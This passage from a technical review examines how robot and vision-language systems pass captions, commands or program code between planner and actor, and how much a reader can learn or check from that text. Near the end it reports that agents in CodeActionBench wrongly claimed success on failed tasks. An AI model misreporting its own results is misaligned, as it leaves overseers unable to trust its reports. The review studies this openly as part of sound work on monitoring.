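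Other designs differ in whether the low-level policy receives the overall task. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) gives its low-level policy the planner's command and the observation, but not the overall task. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) gives its low-level policy the image, the position of the robot's hand, the planner's instruction and the user's instruction. A policy that receives the user's instruction can infer a next step from it, regardless of what the planner has written.

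A planner and an actor inside one network can share more than words. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) notes that the low-level policy can usually also access the network's internal representations of the images and the language, so training does not force it to act through the plan. The plans in that paper are waypoints for the arm, but the same applies to sentences. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, makes the related point that reasoning inside a single policy does not by itself create an interface between two levels. It describes Gemini Robotics 1.5, a Google system that mixes actions with written reasoning and uses a separate model for planning. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) notes that the planner in Helix, a Figure AI system, passes a vector instead of a sentence. A person therefore has no written instruction to read.

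### What happens without the written subtask

Black and colleagues tested how π0.5 performs when it does not write subtasks. One variant trained on the usual data, including subtask examples, but at run time the request went straight to the action model. It came second to the full model on four household tasks, with ten trials per task. A variant that had never trained on subtasks did significantly worse. They conclude that much of the benefit comes from training on subtask examples, and a smaller part from writing the subtask before acting.

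This result is the robot counterpart of language-shaped learning, and it fills the gap in the MiniRTS comparison, at least for housework. It shows that the same network can do nearly as well when it receives the request instead of subtasks, but not that the full model ignores its subtasks. A request such as "place the dishes in the sink" leaves little to plan once the dishes are in view.

Hi Robot was tested on requests that could not be worked out from looking at the table alone, such as clearing away only the trash or "only the yellowish things". The written command seemed to matter more in these tests. Shi and colleagues compared the system with a single VLA that had trained on the same synthetic requests but wrote no commands. The single VLA often reverted to clearing everything, and it did not adapt well when the user changed the request partway through. A human evaluator who did not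 know which system was running scored 20 trials per task and method.

The two findings are compatible, because the single VLA in the Hi Robot experiment learned to map requests to actions but not to predict commands. The experiment did not include a variant trained on commands, like the one that did so well for π0.5, and such training might have closed much of the gap. Hi Robot also has a second model of about three billion parameters and processes the user's request again every second, and both could help even if the second model's output were not a sentence.

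RT-H makes a similar comparison with RT-2, an earlier model that maps the image and task directly to an action. RT-H did better by 15% on average over eight difficult tasks, with ten trials each. Replacing its motion phrases with arbitrary numbers removed much of the advantage. But an intermediate step can help even if people can't read it. Replacing the phrases with automatically found clusters of similar actions lowered performance only slightly, and the clusters did better than the phrases on the two hardest tasks, opening and closing a pistachio jar.

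### What happens when a person writes the message

Replacing the planner with a person shows whether failures come from the message or from its execution. In RT-H, a person watched the robot and typed a different motion whenever it seemed about to fail, and success rates on the eight tasks became very high. The actor also followed typed motions that did not suit the task, such as moving away from a jar it was supposed to close, even though it also receives the task description. These are selected examples, but they show that an actor without a goal bottleneck can still follow the message.

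An offline measurement supports the same conclusion. On the more varied of two datasets, the squared error of RT-H's predicted actions was 23.6 with its own motion phrases and 17.8 with the correct ones, compared with 27.7 for RT-2. Belkhale and colleagues generated the correct phrases automatically from the robot's recorded movements, so the phrases contain some information about the actions RT-H had to predict. The drop in error still shows that the actor uses them.

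A reader learns less from the motion phrases than these results might suggest. "Move arm forward" made the arm approach a napkin dispenser in one scene and dip to avoid a cereal dispenser in another. Belkhale and colleagues count this flexibility as a strength, and it does help the robot, but a reader can't tell from the phrase alone what the arm is reaching for. Hi Robot's "pick up one slice of bread" specifies the target but not how the arm should move. Finer phrases give the actor more guidance but are harder for the planner to get right.

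In Hi Robot, the VLA worked almost flawlessly when an expert typed the commands. Black and colleagues also had an expert command π0.5 and expected this to set an upper bound on performance, but the model did better with its own subtasks than with the expert's. They don't explain why. Perhaps the model had learned which subtasks its actor carries out well, while the expert had to guess. With 40 trials per method, some of the difference could also be chance.

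Hi Robot performed much worse when its planner was GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model without robot training, even though the actor stayed the same. GPT-4o lost track of the task once the robot was moving, labelled one object after another as "plate" or "spoon", and at one point told the robot to "pick up bermuda triangle". A person could see mistakes like these in the text before the arm finished acting on them, but would have to read quickly because Hi Robot can issue a new command every second.

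## Frozen models joined only by captions and prompts

Some systems connect pretrained models by text and train none of them further. They rely on words keeping their usual meanings, since models that never train together can't develop different ones. This also held in Hi Robot when GPT-4o gave commands to the robot's policy, because the two had never trained together. GPT-4o's command to "pick up bermuda triangle" made no sense, but its words still had their usual meanings.

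The private code for the red and blue blocks could arise only because the planner and the actor changed together. If both are frozen, no such code can develop. If only the actor is frozen, a planner that starts writing "red" for "left" gains nothing, because the actor still responds to "red" as it did before.

Freezing also has practical advantages. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *From Images to Textual Prompts*, point out that joint training makes a vision model and a language model depend on each other, so upgrading the language model means training the whole system again. Training Flamingo this way took two weeks on 1,536 specialised processors. Frozen models can be swapped for one another, which also allows a rough test for private codes. Such a code should only work between the models that developed it. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple LLM Framework for Long-Range Video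 Question-Answering*, gave the same captioner's output to five language models that had never trained with it. The five models answered 51% to 61% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options.

But freezing a model only preserves the meaning it already gives a word, which can differ from the English meaning. The interpreter that turned "regulation" into "regulatinun" had fixed weights too. Messages between frozen models can also be false or incomplete.

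### Socratic Models, module by module

*Socratic Models* describes several systems of this kind, and the simplest writes captions for photographs. It uses CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, and GPT-3, which generates text but does not take images as input. CLIP first compares the photo with long lists of places and objects, and with a few image types and phrases such as "are two people". A script puts the best matches into a prompt template, and GPT-3 writes candidate captions, 20 per image in the experiments. CLIP then compares the candidates with the photo, and the system returns the best match.

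GPT-3 receives information about the photo only through the prompt, which is a strict bottleneck, but the system as a whole bypasses it because CLIP uses the photo again in the last step to select one of 20 candidate captions. That selection can add up to log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information about the photo, and no text records why CLIP selected that caption. This seems fairly harmless for captions but would matter more if the candidates were actions.

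On 100 test photos, the system scored 44.5 on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with captions that people wrote. ZeroCap, the best earlier method without task-specific training, scored 18.0, and ClipCap, which was trained on the dataset's own images and captions, scored 152.4. Part of the gap comes from style, since adding three sample captions to the prompt raised the score to 76.3. The system also tends to miss details such as the colour of a shirt, a facial expression or how objects are arranged, because CLIP's lists contain little about them.

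In a second system, GPT-3 also reads the article that a picture illustrates, then writes either a caption linking the picture to the article or a description of what the picture shows. Leaving out everything CLIP had detected lowered the score for descriptions from 22.6 to 20.6 but raised the score for captions from 38.9 to 40.1. The article alone was enough to write the captions, much as the image alone was enough for most LIBERO tasks. The paper acknowledges that GPT-3 may also have seen some of these articles in training. Either way, a system can receive visual information as text and produce good output without using it.

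A third system matches videos to captions. Google's speech recogniser transcribes the sound, GPT-3 summarises the transcript, and another language model scores how similar each candidate caption is to the summary. The system multiplies this score by CLIP's score for how similar the caption is to the video frames. The right caption came first for 44.7% of videos, compared with 40.3% for CLIP alone, so the text helped. But the choice also depends on the CLIP score, which never passes through language. SayCan, a robot system discussed below, makes its choices in a similar way.

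For long first-person videos, the modules write a timestamped log of events, and GPT-3 uses it to answer questions. When asked why the camera wearer had gone to the front porch, GPT-3 answered that it was to receive a package. A reader can check this answer against the log but can't verify that the log matches the video.

The last example is a simulated robot arm. An object detector lists the blocks and bowls on the table, a language model turns the user's request into steps, and a pretrained policy carries out each step. The language model is therefore the actor when it receives the list of objects and the planner when it sends an instruction to the policy. It can also write the steps as lines of code. The policy also observes the table directly.

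### What a caption leaves out

Question answering makes it easier to measure how much accuracy is lost by relying on captions. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA*, introduced PICa, a system in which a captioning model describes the image and GPT-3 receives the caption, the question and up to 16 solved examples. They tested it on VQAv2, a collection of questions about details of photographs. The table also includes published figures for people and for Oscar, a model that uses image features and was trained on the task.

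| Who answers | What they have besides the question | VQAv2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Nothing | 40.8% |
| People | Captions | 57.5% |
| People | The image | 83.3% |
| GPT-3 in PICa | Machine-written caption and object tags | 56.1% |
| GPT-3 in PICa | Five human captions | 59.7% |
| Oscar | Image features | 73.8% |

PICa scored about 18 points less than Oscar, but this gap doesn't isolate the effect of the bottleneck, because Oscar learned from the full training set and GPT-3 from a handful of examples. The human scores are better evidence. People scored about 26 points lower with captions than with the image, and GPT-3 did about as well as people when both had captions. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the captions themselves, and a model that used them better would have recovered little of it.

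A short inequality shows why. Let o be the image, q the question, z the caption and a the answer. If the reader receives only q and z, then

I(o; a | q) ≤ I(o; z | q)

The answer cannot contain more information about the image than the caption does. If a caption mentions giraffes without counting them, and three, four and five are equally likely, even a perfect reader will be right only a third of the time. PICa got a giraffe count wrong, and it answered "black" when asked the color of a man's red jacket, which the caption didn't mention. The caption said only that he was flying through the air on a snowboard.

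A language model that reads captions can still guess well, and its correct guesses look the same as correct readings. PICa gave the correct colour, white, for the walls of a bedroom, although the caption mentioned no wall colour. Results on OK-VQA, a benchmark whose questions need outside knowledge such as the year a type of vehicle was invented, show more clearly how often this happens. PICa scored 30.1% with no description of the image, 48.0% with captions and tags, and 53.3% with five human captions instead. More than half of the 48 points were therefore achievable without any information about the picture.

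PICa nevertheless beat the best earlier OK-VQA system, which scored 39.4% despite using the images and training on the whole dataset. PICa did better because GPT-3 contained more knowledge. A comparison between a system given captions and one given images can therefore favour either, depending on which has the stronger language model and whether the questions are about image details or background knowledge.

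PICa also has a small side channel through which the image influences GPT-3's prompt, besides the caption. CLIP helps choose the solved examples for the prompt by comparing their images with the new one. Choosing examples by question alone gave 45.8% on OK-VQA, and choosing by question and image gave 46.5%. The gain is small, but someone who inspected only the caption would miss the image's influence on the choice of examples.

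To answer questions about long videos, Zhang and colleagues cut each video into one-second clips, caption every clip and give the captions in order to a language model. On 500 questions about first-person videos, GPT-3.5 scored 55.2% with captions from LaViLa, a captioner trained on similar footage, and 45.2% to 50.6% with three other captioners. Human captions raised the score to 66.0%. GPT-4 scored 61.2% with LaViLa's captions, so both the captions and the language model were limiting accuracy. Captioning only one second in eight lowered the score by just two points, which suggests that many captions repeated one another. The system also outperformed all earlier methods on this benchmark, including models built to process long videos directly. Language models at that time were apparently better than those models at following a long sequence of events, by enough to outweigh what the captions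 omitted.

### Captions written for one question

A generic caption describes whatever stands out. Guo and colleagues give the example of a picture of an orange boat in front of wind turbines. If the caption mentions only the boat, a language model cannot answer a question about which items in the background are spinning and can produce electricity. Their system, Img2LLM, first finds the parts of the image that match the question. It then samples 20 patches, favoring those parts, writes 100 captions from the patches and drops captions that match their patches poorly. It also turns phrases from the captions into questions and answers about the same image, which serve as solved examples.

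A frozen language model with 30 billion parameters scored 18.1% on VQAv2 when given only the question. It scored 46.1% with captions added, 57.9% with synthetic question-answer pairs added instead, and 59.5% with both. The synthetic pairs describe the picture but also show the model what sort of answer to give, so their advantage does not come only from visual information. With the largest language model, Img2LLM scored 5.6 points higher than Flamingo, which takes the image itself as input, though these two systems again differ in more than the bottleneck.

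Hu, Hua and colleagues (2022) ran a better-controlled comparison in *PromptCap*. They trained a captioner that receives the question along with the image and compared it with the generic captioner they had started from, keeping GPT-3 frozen and the rest of the system the same. They also replaced GPT-3 with Flan-T5, a much smaller language model.

| Language model and captions | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA | VQAv2 |
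|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, generic captions | 56.6% | 51.0% | 64.9% |
| GPT-3, question-specific captions | 60.4% | 56.3% | 74.1% |
| Flan-T5, question-specific captions | 42.0% | 41.5% | 70.9% |

PromptCap's question-specific captions helped most on VQAv2, where visual details matter most, and brought GPT-3 roughly level with Oscar. On OK-VQA the system beat Flamingo, which had scored 57.8% with the image and 32 solved examples. In one example, a generic caption describes only a traffic light on a city street. When the question is what kind of food the restaurant on the sign serves, PromptCap's caption includes the word "McDonald's", which the language model can use to answer.

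However, the captioner has to do more of the work of answering the question. To make its training captions, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3 a question, the correct answer and human captions of the image, and asked for a caption that would help someone answer. A captioner trained on such examples will often put the answer itself into the caption. This fits the last row of the table, where the weaker reader lost 18 points on OK-VQA but only 3 on VQAv2, where copying a detail from the caption may be enough. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to VQAv2 requiring less outside knowledge, which is compatible with this explanation. A person can read in the caption that the picture shows evening, but the vision model leaves no readable record of how it got from the pixels to "evening".

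PromptCap also complicates the argument from freezing. GPT-3 wrote five candidate captions for every training question, then tried to answer the question from each one. The caption that led to the best answer became the training example. GPT-3's weights never changed, but its answers determined what the captioner learned from, so the captioner could have learned odd phrasings that happened to work on GPT-3. This is unlikely, because when several captions worked equally well, the one most similar to human captions was chosen. Flan-T5 would also hardly have scored 70.9% with captions that relied heavily on quirks of GPT-3.

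More recently, *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) concludes that perception is a dominant limit on how well vision-language models reason about images, and that longer reasoning alone cannot make up for perceptual errors. These models receive the image directly, so removing the caption does not eliminate such errors. How much captioning hurts performance seems to depend heavily on the subject of the image, as in Cagliyan and colleagues' results for food and flowers.

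*Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (2025) pairs a model that writes captions with a separate language model that reasons about them. In one test, the same vision-language model did both jobs and scored 46.1%, better than when it answered in a single step. It could still see the image in the second step, so the result supports describing a picture before answering but provides little evidence about hiding it. Training the separate language model on the captions brought only marginal gains. If a strong language model already understands captions this well, keeping it frozen sacrifices little accuracy.

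### A choice between two robot skills

A robot needs more than a description of the scene, because a language model can propose something the robot is unable to do. Asked for help with a spilled drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner when there is none. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with SayCan, a system for a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot has a set of pretrained skills, each with a short label such as "pick up the sponge". SayCan uses the language model to score how likely each label is as the next step of the plan, instead of letting it write freely. A second network, the value function, uses the camera image to estimate how likely each skill is to succeed from the robot's current position.

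With i for the user's instruction, s for the current state and ℓ for a label, SayCan ranks the skills by

p(progress | i, s, ℓ) ∝ p(success | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | i)

The formula assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, and that a successful skill's chance of making progress equals the probability that it was the right skill to choose. The robot executes the skill with the highest product. SayCan then adds that skill's label to the prompt and scores all the skills again, repeating until "done" has the highest product.

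Suppose a user asks for an apple and there are two candidate skills. The numbers are invented.

| Skill | Language score | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the apple | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Find an apple | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The language model ranks picking up the apple above finding one, but the robot goes looking for an apple because picking it up has a feasibility of only 0.1. The plan then reads "1. find an apple", which correctly describes the robot's next action but omits both the language model's ranking and the feasibility score that reversed it. The robot would have chosen to pick up the apple at any feasibility above 0.27 / 0.5 = 0.54, so a moderate change in the camera image can change the choice even when the prompt stays the same.

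Ahn and colleagues describe the sequence of steps as fully explainable, and they show both scores for each candidate on screen. An operator can therefore see that feasibility decided the choice, but the display doesn't show why the feasibility is 0.1. The apple may be out of view, or the network may have failed to recognise an apple right in front of the robot. The value functions come from reinforcement learning, whereas many of the skills that worked best came from imitating demonstrations. For those skills, the feasibility score describes a different policy from the one that moves the arm.

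SayCan planned much better with the value function than without it. Human raters judged its plans for 101 instructions in a mock kitchen and found 84% correct. When Ahn and colleagues removed the value function and took the label with the highest language score, 67% were correct. For the 11 instructions that depended most on the robot's current situation, such as putting down a can it might already be holding, the share fell from 64% to 18%. A variant that let the language model write freely and matched each step to the nearest label got 74% of plans correct overall.

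The language model was just as necessary. A policy that received the user's full instruction without a planner completed none of the 101 tasks. When the policy received the most similar known command instead, it completed 9% of the tasks, all of which needed only one skill.

Ahn and colleagues attribute 35% of SayCan's errors to the value function and 65% to the language model, which often stopped too early on long tasks and had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack other than an apple.

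### Writing failures back into the prompt

SayCan adds a skill's label to the prompt whether or not the skill worked. If the robot drops a can, the plan still lists "pick up the can" as a completed step, and the language model continues from there. The value function may detect the failure, but it can only change the scores for the next choice and can't pass a description of what happened to the language model.

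*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added this information as text. After each skill, a success detector reports whether it worked, and an object recogniser can list what is in view. The language model can also ask questions about the scene, which a person answered in the experiments. Like a question-specific caption, an answer can supply a detail that a standard description would leave out.

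They tested the first two kinds of feedback on a real robot arm that stacked blocks and sorted objects into groups, with random errors added to its movements. Each figure for a single task comes from ten runs.

| Text feedback during the task | Stacking | Sorting | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a list of objects at the start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Updated list of objects | 40% | 50% | 45% |
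| Success reports | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Both | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The first row resembles the robot demonstration in *Socratic Models*. Removing the success reports from the full system lowered performance by 45 points, and the robot did not retry failed grasps. When only the updated list was removed, performance fell by 50 points and the plan never included objects that had been out of sight at the start. Twenty runs per row is a small sample, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

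In the kitchen, Huang and colleagues added text feedback to SayCan and ran 120 trials, in some of which people deliberately made the robot's skills fail. SayCan alone succeeded in 30.8% of trials, SayCan with success reports in 48.7%, and SayCan with success reports and object lists in 60.4%. In the trials with interference, SayCan alone almost never succeeded. People supplied the object lists, so the last figure depends on accurate descriptions, and a real recogniser would probably do somewhat worse. The system still used the value function, which Huang and colleagues note does not "communicate back to the language model". The language model now received reports of failed grasps, but it still did not receive the value function's scores, which might overrule its next choice.

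A simulated version of the table-top task compared Inner Monologue with CLIPort, which received the image and the user's whole instruction without a language model to plan the steps. CLIPort could not determine when to stop, so one variant had outside help with stopping. This variant put all the blocks into one bowl in 94% of trials, compared with 56% for the best version of Inner Monologue. On a task that CLIPort had not been trained on, putting each block into the bowl of the same colour, the variant scored 0% and Inner Monologue scored 82%. Planning in text helped most when the task was new, but the comparison favours Inner Monologue because its feedback came from scripts.

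Text feedback can also be wrong. The robot repeats a completed step if the detector falsely reports a failure, and the language model plans from an incorrect description of the table if the detector falsely reports a success. The language model also sometimes ignored correct feedback and proposed skills for objects that were not there.

In some cases, the text changed the plan as a reader would expect. The robot failed to lift a purple block that was deliberately too heavy. When the prompt included this information, the language model proposed finding a lighter block, and the robot completed the task. When a person wrote "please stop", the model ended the plan. Huang and colleagues report that such behaviour was less consistent in some cases than in others.

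### Only text goes in, but more than text decides

In these designs, a language model without a visual input receives only text about the scene. A log of its prompts therefore contains all the information it was given, and an engineer can change one line, run the same frozen model again and check whether its preferred step changes. Other modules aren't restricted to text. In SayCan, the value function can override the language model's preference, and the skill that carries out the chosen step takes the camera image as input.

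The skill does not receive the user's request, so information about the goal reaches it only through the label, as in Hi Robot. But if the label is "pick up the apple", the skill uses the image to determine which apple to take and how to grasp it.

A robot can fail at a task even when its plan is correct. In a real kitchen, 81% of SayCan's plans were correct, but the robot completed only 60% of the tasks. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers, all 21 plans were correct, but the robot carried out only a third of them. A person can see from a correct plan what the robot will attempt, which is often what they need to know to stop it, but they can't reliably predict where the objects will end up.

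Freezing the language model does not make its choices easier to explain, because its score for each label still comes from a network with 540 billion weights. Ahn and colleagues tried a variant in which the model writes a sentence explaining the request before it scores the skills, such as that the user wants a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine. This helped with negation in the examples they show, so the sentence may well have influenced the scores, but they did not test whether a different sentence would have led to a different skill. Yang and colleagues instead added "This is because" to PICa's finished answer and let GPT-3 continue. The reasons it gave were sensible, for instance that people usually buy food at a grocery store, but GPT-3 wrote them after the answer was fixed.

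## Program code as the text between planner and actor

If the planner's message is a program, the actor can be an ordinary interpreter, which executes a given statement by the same rules every time. In a language like Python, those rules are documented in the manual. Freezing a model also keeps the meaning it gives to a word stable, but that meaning isn't documented anywhere. The neural interpreter edited "regulation" incorrectly, but Python would have edited it correctly if given the string-editing rule as code.

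Let z be the program and v₁, …, vₙ the values that outside functions return while it runs. Leaving aside programs that draw random numbers, the action is

a = run(z, v₁, …, vₙ)

A program that calls no outside functions is a strict bottleneck. One that calls a camera function is a partial bottleneck, but its text shows where information about the scene enters. This makes code the strongest case for reading a system's behaviour from its text, although how much a reader learns depends on what the outside functions do.

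### How Code as Policies turns a request into a program

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, write Python for robots. The prompt lists the available functions and gives a few examples, each with a request written as a comment and the code that fulfils it. The user's request comes last, also as a comment, and Codex writes the code to follow it. A script rejects any program that imports libraries, uses names starting with two underscores, or calls Python's commands for running further code, and Python runs the programs that pass. The check keeps a program within the functions it was given but doesn't test whether a movement is safe.

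The code Codex writes may also call functions that don't exist yet. The system finds them and has Codex write each one, then does the same for any missing functions inside those. On 37 robot-programming problems, the largest Codex model solved 95% this way and 81% when it wrote everything in one piece.

SayCan could only choose from a list of trained skills, so it would have needed a separate skill to move a can "a bit to the right". A program can compute the new position. Liang and colleagues compared three systems on a simulated tabletop with ten blocks and ten bowls, running 50 trials per task. One was CLIPort, which had trained on 30,000 demonstrations. The other two were language models prompted with a few examples, one writing plans in sentences and the other writing code. "Details" in the results table include which object to move and which corner to put it in.

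| Tasks | Instructions and details | CLIPort | Plans in sentences | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step | Both familiar | 78.8% | 86.4% | 97.2% |
| Multi-step | New details | 36.8% | 88.0% | 97.6% |
| Multi-step | Both new | 0.0% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Spatial | Both familiar | 97.3% | – | 89.3% |
| Spatial | New details | 0.0% | – | 73.3% |
| Spatial | Both new | 0.0% | – | 62.0% |

The sentence planner was not scored on spatial tasks, such as placing blocks along a diagonal, because these tasks need exact coordinates. Code has an advantage partly because Python does the arithmetic. On a separate test of 51 questions about listed object positions, the language model got 98% right by writing code, 58% by reasoning in sentences and 35% by answering directly.

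### A red block to the left of a bowl

Suppose a user asks a robot to put the red block to the left of the blue bowl. A program in the style of Liang and colleagues needs three lines:

```python
bowl = get_pos('blue bowl')
target = bowl + [-0.3, 0]
put_first_on_second('red block', target)
```

Positions are in metres, and the first coordinate is the distance from the left edge of the table. The example values below are invented.

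| Value | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the two objects | "red block", "blue bowl" | Fixed by the code |
| Offset | 30 cm to the left | Fixed by the code |
| Position of the bowl | (0.50, 0.20) | Returned by a learned detector |
| Target | (0.20, 0.20) | Computed by Python from the two rows above |
| Position of the red block | (0.70, 0.40) | Found inside the last call, not shown in the program |
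| Grasp and path of the arm | – | Produced by a learned skill |

The last row assumes that a trained policy such as CLIPort does the picking and placing. Liang and colleagues used a fixed script instead on their real tabletop robot.

A reader can foresee several failures before the arm moves. If the bowl is 20 cm from the left edge, the target is at −0.10, which is off the table, and no line checks for this. Another object may already be at the target. If there are two blue bowls, the program doesn't specify which one to use. And if the arm drops the block on the way, the program will finish without detecting the drop, because it never checks the table again.

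Other failures are invisible in the text. If the detector mistakes a blue plate for the bowl, Python will correctly compute a position to the left of the plate. Liang and colleagues attribute many of their real-world failures to inaccurate detections. A reader can see from the program where such an error would enter, but not whether it has occurred. Printing the bowl's position and waiting for approval before moving would help, since an operator could compare the number with the table. The grasp has no comparable number to check, since it depends on the skill's own perception of the scene.

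Programs that answer questions about images depend even more on learned functions. In *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022), GPT-3 sees a few examples, then writes a program that calls vision modules on the image. The system, VisProg, also displays each module's output. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) similarly generates Python code that calls existing vision and language models. Neither system needs further training.

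Such a program can look up the detail a question is about, which a caption written beforehand may omit. To count giraffes, it can call a detector and count the boxes. If there are four boxes, the answer is "four", but the program doesn't explain why the detector found four. In an extreme case, the program could be a single call that passes the whole question to a neural network. Python would execute it exactly, but the reader would learn nothing about how the network reached its answer.

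Program code can also direct a robot. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a program uses a vision-language-action model as one of its tools, and the code determines how to divide the task, when it is complete and how to recover from failures. A reader can follow those decisions in the code, but not the movements the model produces between them.

### Comments and names

Python ignores comments and treats variable names as arbitrary labels. If the second line of the block program added 0.3 instead of −0.3, the block would go to the right, even if the variable were called "left_of_bowl" and a comment above it described placing the block on the left. Comments and names are the easiest parts to read, especially for people who don't program, but they affect the action no more than an explanation written after the decision.

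Function names matter to the model that writes the code. Liang and colleagues found that more specific names gave more consistent results. When Codex has to write a missing function, the function's name is often its main clue to what the function should do. The name then works as a message from one call of the model to the next. Codex may misread it, so a reader has to check the function's code to be sure what it does.

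Names in quotation marks are different again because a neural network interprets them. The detector in the tabletop experiments found blocks more reliably when the program called them "square". Using that word makes the robot work better but makes the program a slightly less accurate description.

A program can also contain an explanation that nothing checks. In one example, a user asks the robot why it stopped moving, and Codex writes a line that makes the robot say "I stopped moving because I saw a banana." The explanation is true, because the previous program moved the robot until the detector found a banana. But the interpreter only runs the line that makes the robot speak, and would do the same if the explanation were false.

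Training can widen the gap between code and comments. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small code-writing model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on whether its programs completed the task. Its success rate at lifting a cube rose from 25% to 80% in simulation and from 24% to 84% on a real arm. Training could not give the executed statements a private meaning, as it could with "red" and "blue", because it did not change how Python runs them. But a reward for completing the task does not favor accurate comments, and the published results don't show whether the comments became less accurate.

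### A solver that computes the answer

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar et al., 2023) uses code to connect a model's reasoning to its answer. In an ordinary reasoning trace, the answer need not follow from the steps. In one of the paper's examples, the model answers 0 although its reasoning never mentions that number. In the paper's method, a language model translates the question into comments and code, and a deterministic solver computes the answer from the code alone.

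If three cars are in a car park and two more arrive, the code stores 3 and 2 and adds them. Changing the 3 to a 4 changes the answer from 5 to 6. The bottleneck is strict because the solver that runs the code never receives the question. For other kinds of question, the solver is a logic engine or a planning program. For a request to SayCan's kitchen robot, for example, the language model writes only the goal, and the planning program finds the steps.

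The method did better than ordinary reasoning traces on 9 of 10 benchmarks, with relative accuracy gains of 6.3% on mathematical word problems and 21.4% on questions about family relationships.

Lyu and colleagues guarantee that the answer, right or wrong, follows from the program. They do not claim that anyone can tell why the language model wrote that program, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* page lists making the translation step interpretable as an open challenge. The comments are also not guaranteed to match the code, because the main experiments did not require them to.

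The guarantee is more useful for some questions than for others. In the car park problem, a reader can check the 3 and the 2 against the text. But to answer whether a pear would sink in water, the language model recalls the densities of pears and water, writes them into the program as facts, and leaves only the comparison to the solver, so nearly all the possible errors occur before the solver starts. If the model had already reached an answer, it could write a density to fit it, and the answer would still follow from the program.

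*Logic-LM* (2023) states that the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly. Correct formulation is hard to ensure. *HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems, combines independent translations by two models with several audits and expert review, but still cannot rule out that everyone misread a problem in the same way.

### Programs that last until the next observation

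A program written in advance has to allow for everything that might happen, so many agents write a new one after seeing the result of the last. *Voyager* (2023) describes such an agent, which plays Minecraft. One language-model component proposes a task, a second writes code for it, and a third checks the result. If the code fails, the second component gets the error messages and the third's criticism and tries again, making at most four attempts. Successful code goes into a library for later programs to use. *VoyagerVision* (2025) explains that Voyager's model takes only text as input, including lists of nearby blocks and of the items the character carries.

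A library makes new programs shorter but not necessarily easier to understand, because what they do depends on the stored functions. A function enters the library after succeeding at one task, which doesn't show that it will work on other tasks.

Fu and colleagues compared kinds of feedback for models that write robot programs. Most models did better when they could write a new program after receiving the error messages and printed output of the last one. Adding camera images to this text made the results worse, and the researchers suspect this is because models have rarely trained on code together with images of physical tasks. The best results came from a text bottleneck between the camera and the code-writing model, where a separate vision-language model described what had changed in the scene.

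Fixing the whole program in advance appears to lower an agent's success rate. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a set of tools written as code, such as one that picks up an object and places it elsewhere. The models succeeded in 24% of simulated episodes when they wrote one program over these tools and let it run, and in 56% when they chose each tool after seeing the result of the last one. A good part of the difference comes from one task, swapping blocks, without which the figures are 27.5% and 47.5%. Both gaps are uncertain because there were only five episodes per task and model, but choosing tools one at a time did better with or without that task.

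An agent that selects its next action after each tool call is harder to predict over a whole task than one that follows a program. A reader can see from each call what the robot will attempt next, such as picking up a block and putting it in a bowl. A neural network then processes the new images and selects the next call, with no program limiting its options. Someone who approves every call can still stop a bad one, but can't review the entire plan beforehand.

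In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), a language model develops a program over ten practice episodes. The program then stays fixed for all the tests, so there is time to read it. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a system in which people check the code's quality and safety before it runs on the robot.

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang et al., 2026) examined what goes wrong when agents write and revise their own robot code. Nine combinations of model and software attempted 25 simulated tasks three times each. Success rates ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%, with GPT-6 Astra the best. In 280 of the 491 failed attempts, the robot was not confirmed to have reached the place where it had to act. In another 122, it got there but did not complete the step, or completed it and then lost the result, for instance by dropping the object. The robot often carried out its commanded motions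 successfully in failed attempts, so even a correct prediction of the arm's movements would not have revealed the outcome.

Agents also had to report at the end whether they had succeeded. Claude Opus 5 wrongly claimed success in 13 of its 38 failed attempts with the benchmark's standard software, and GPT-6 Astra in 3 of its 20. The same models wrote the code and the reports, but no interpreter checked the reports against what had happened.

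### Comparisons with neural policies

Programs and neural policies differ most clearly when the request changes. Fu and colleagues combined their best ideas in CaP-Agent0, an agent that describes the scene in words, drafts several programs at each step, merges them into one and revises it after seeing the result. They tested it on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO that changes the familiar tasks. The table gives the success rates of CaP-Agent0 and π0.5, the strongest of the three VLAs compared.

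| Suite | Change | π0.5 | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Objects trade places | 17% | 22% |
| Goal | Objects trade places | 38% | 26% |
| Spatial | Objects trade places | 20% | 12% |
| Object | Request names another object | 1% | 18% |
| Goal | Request names another object | 0% | 17% |
| Spatial | Request names another object | 1% | 14% |

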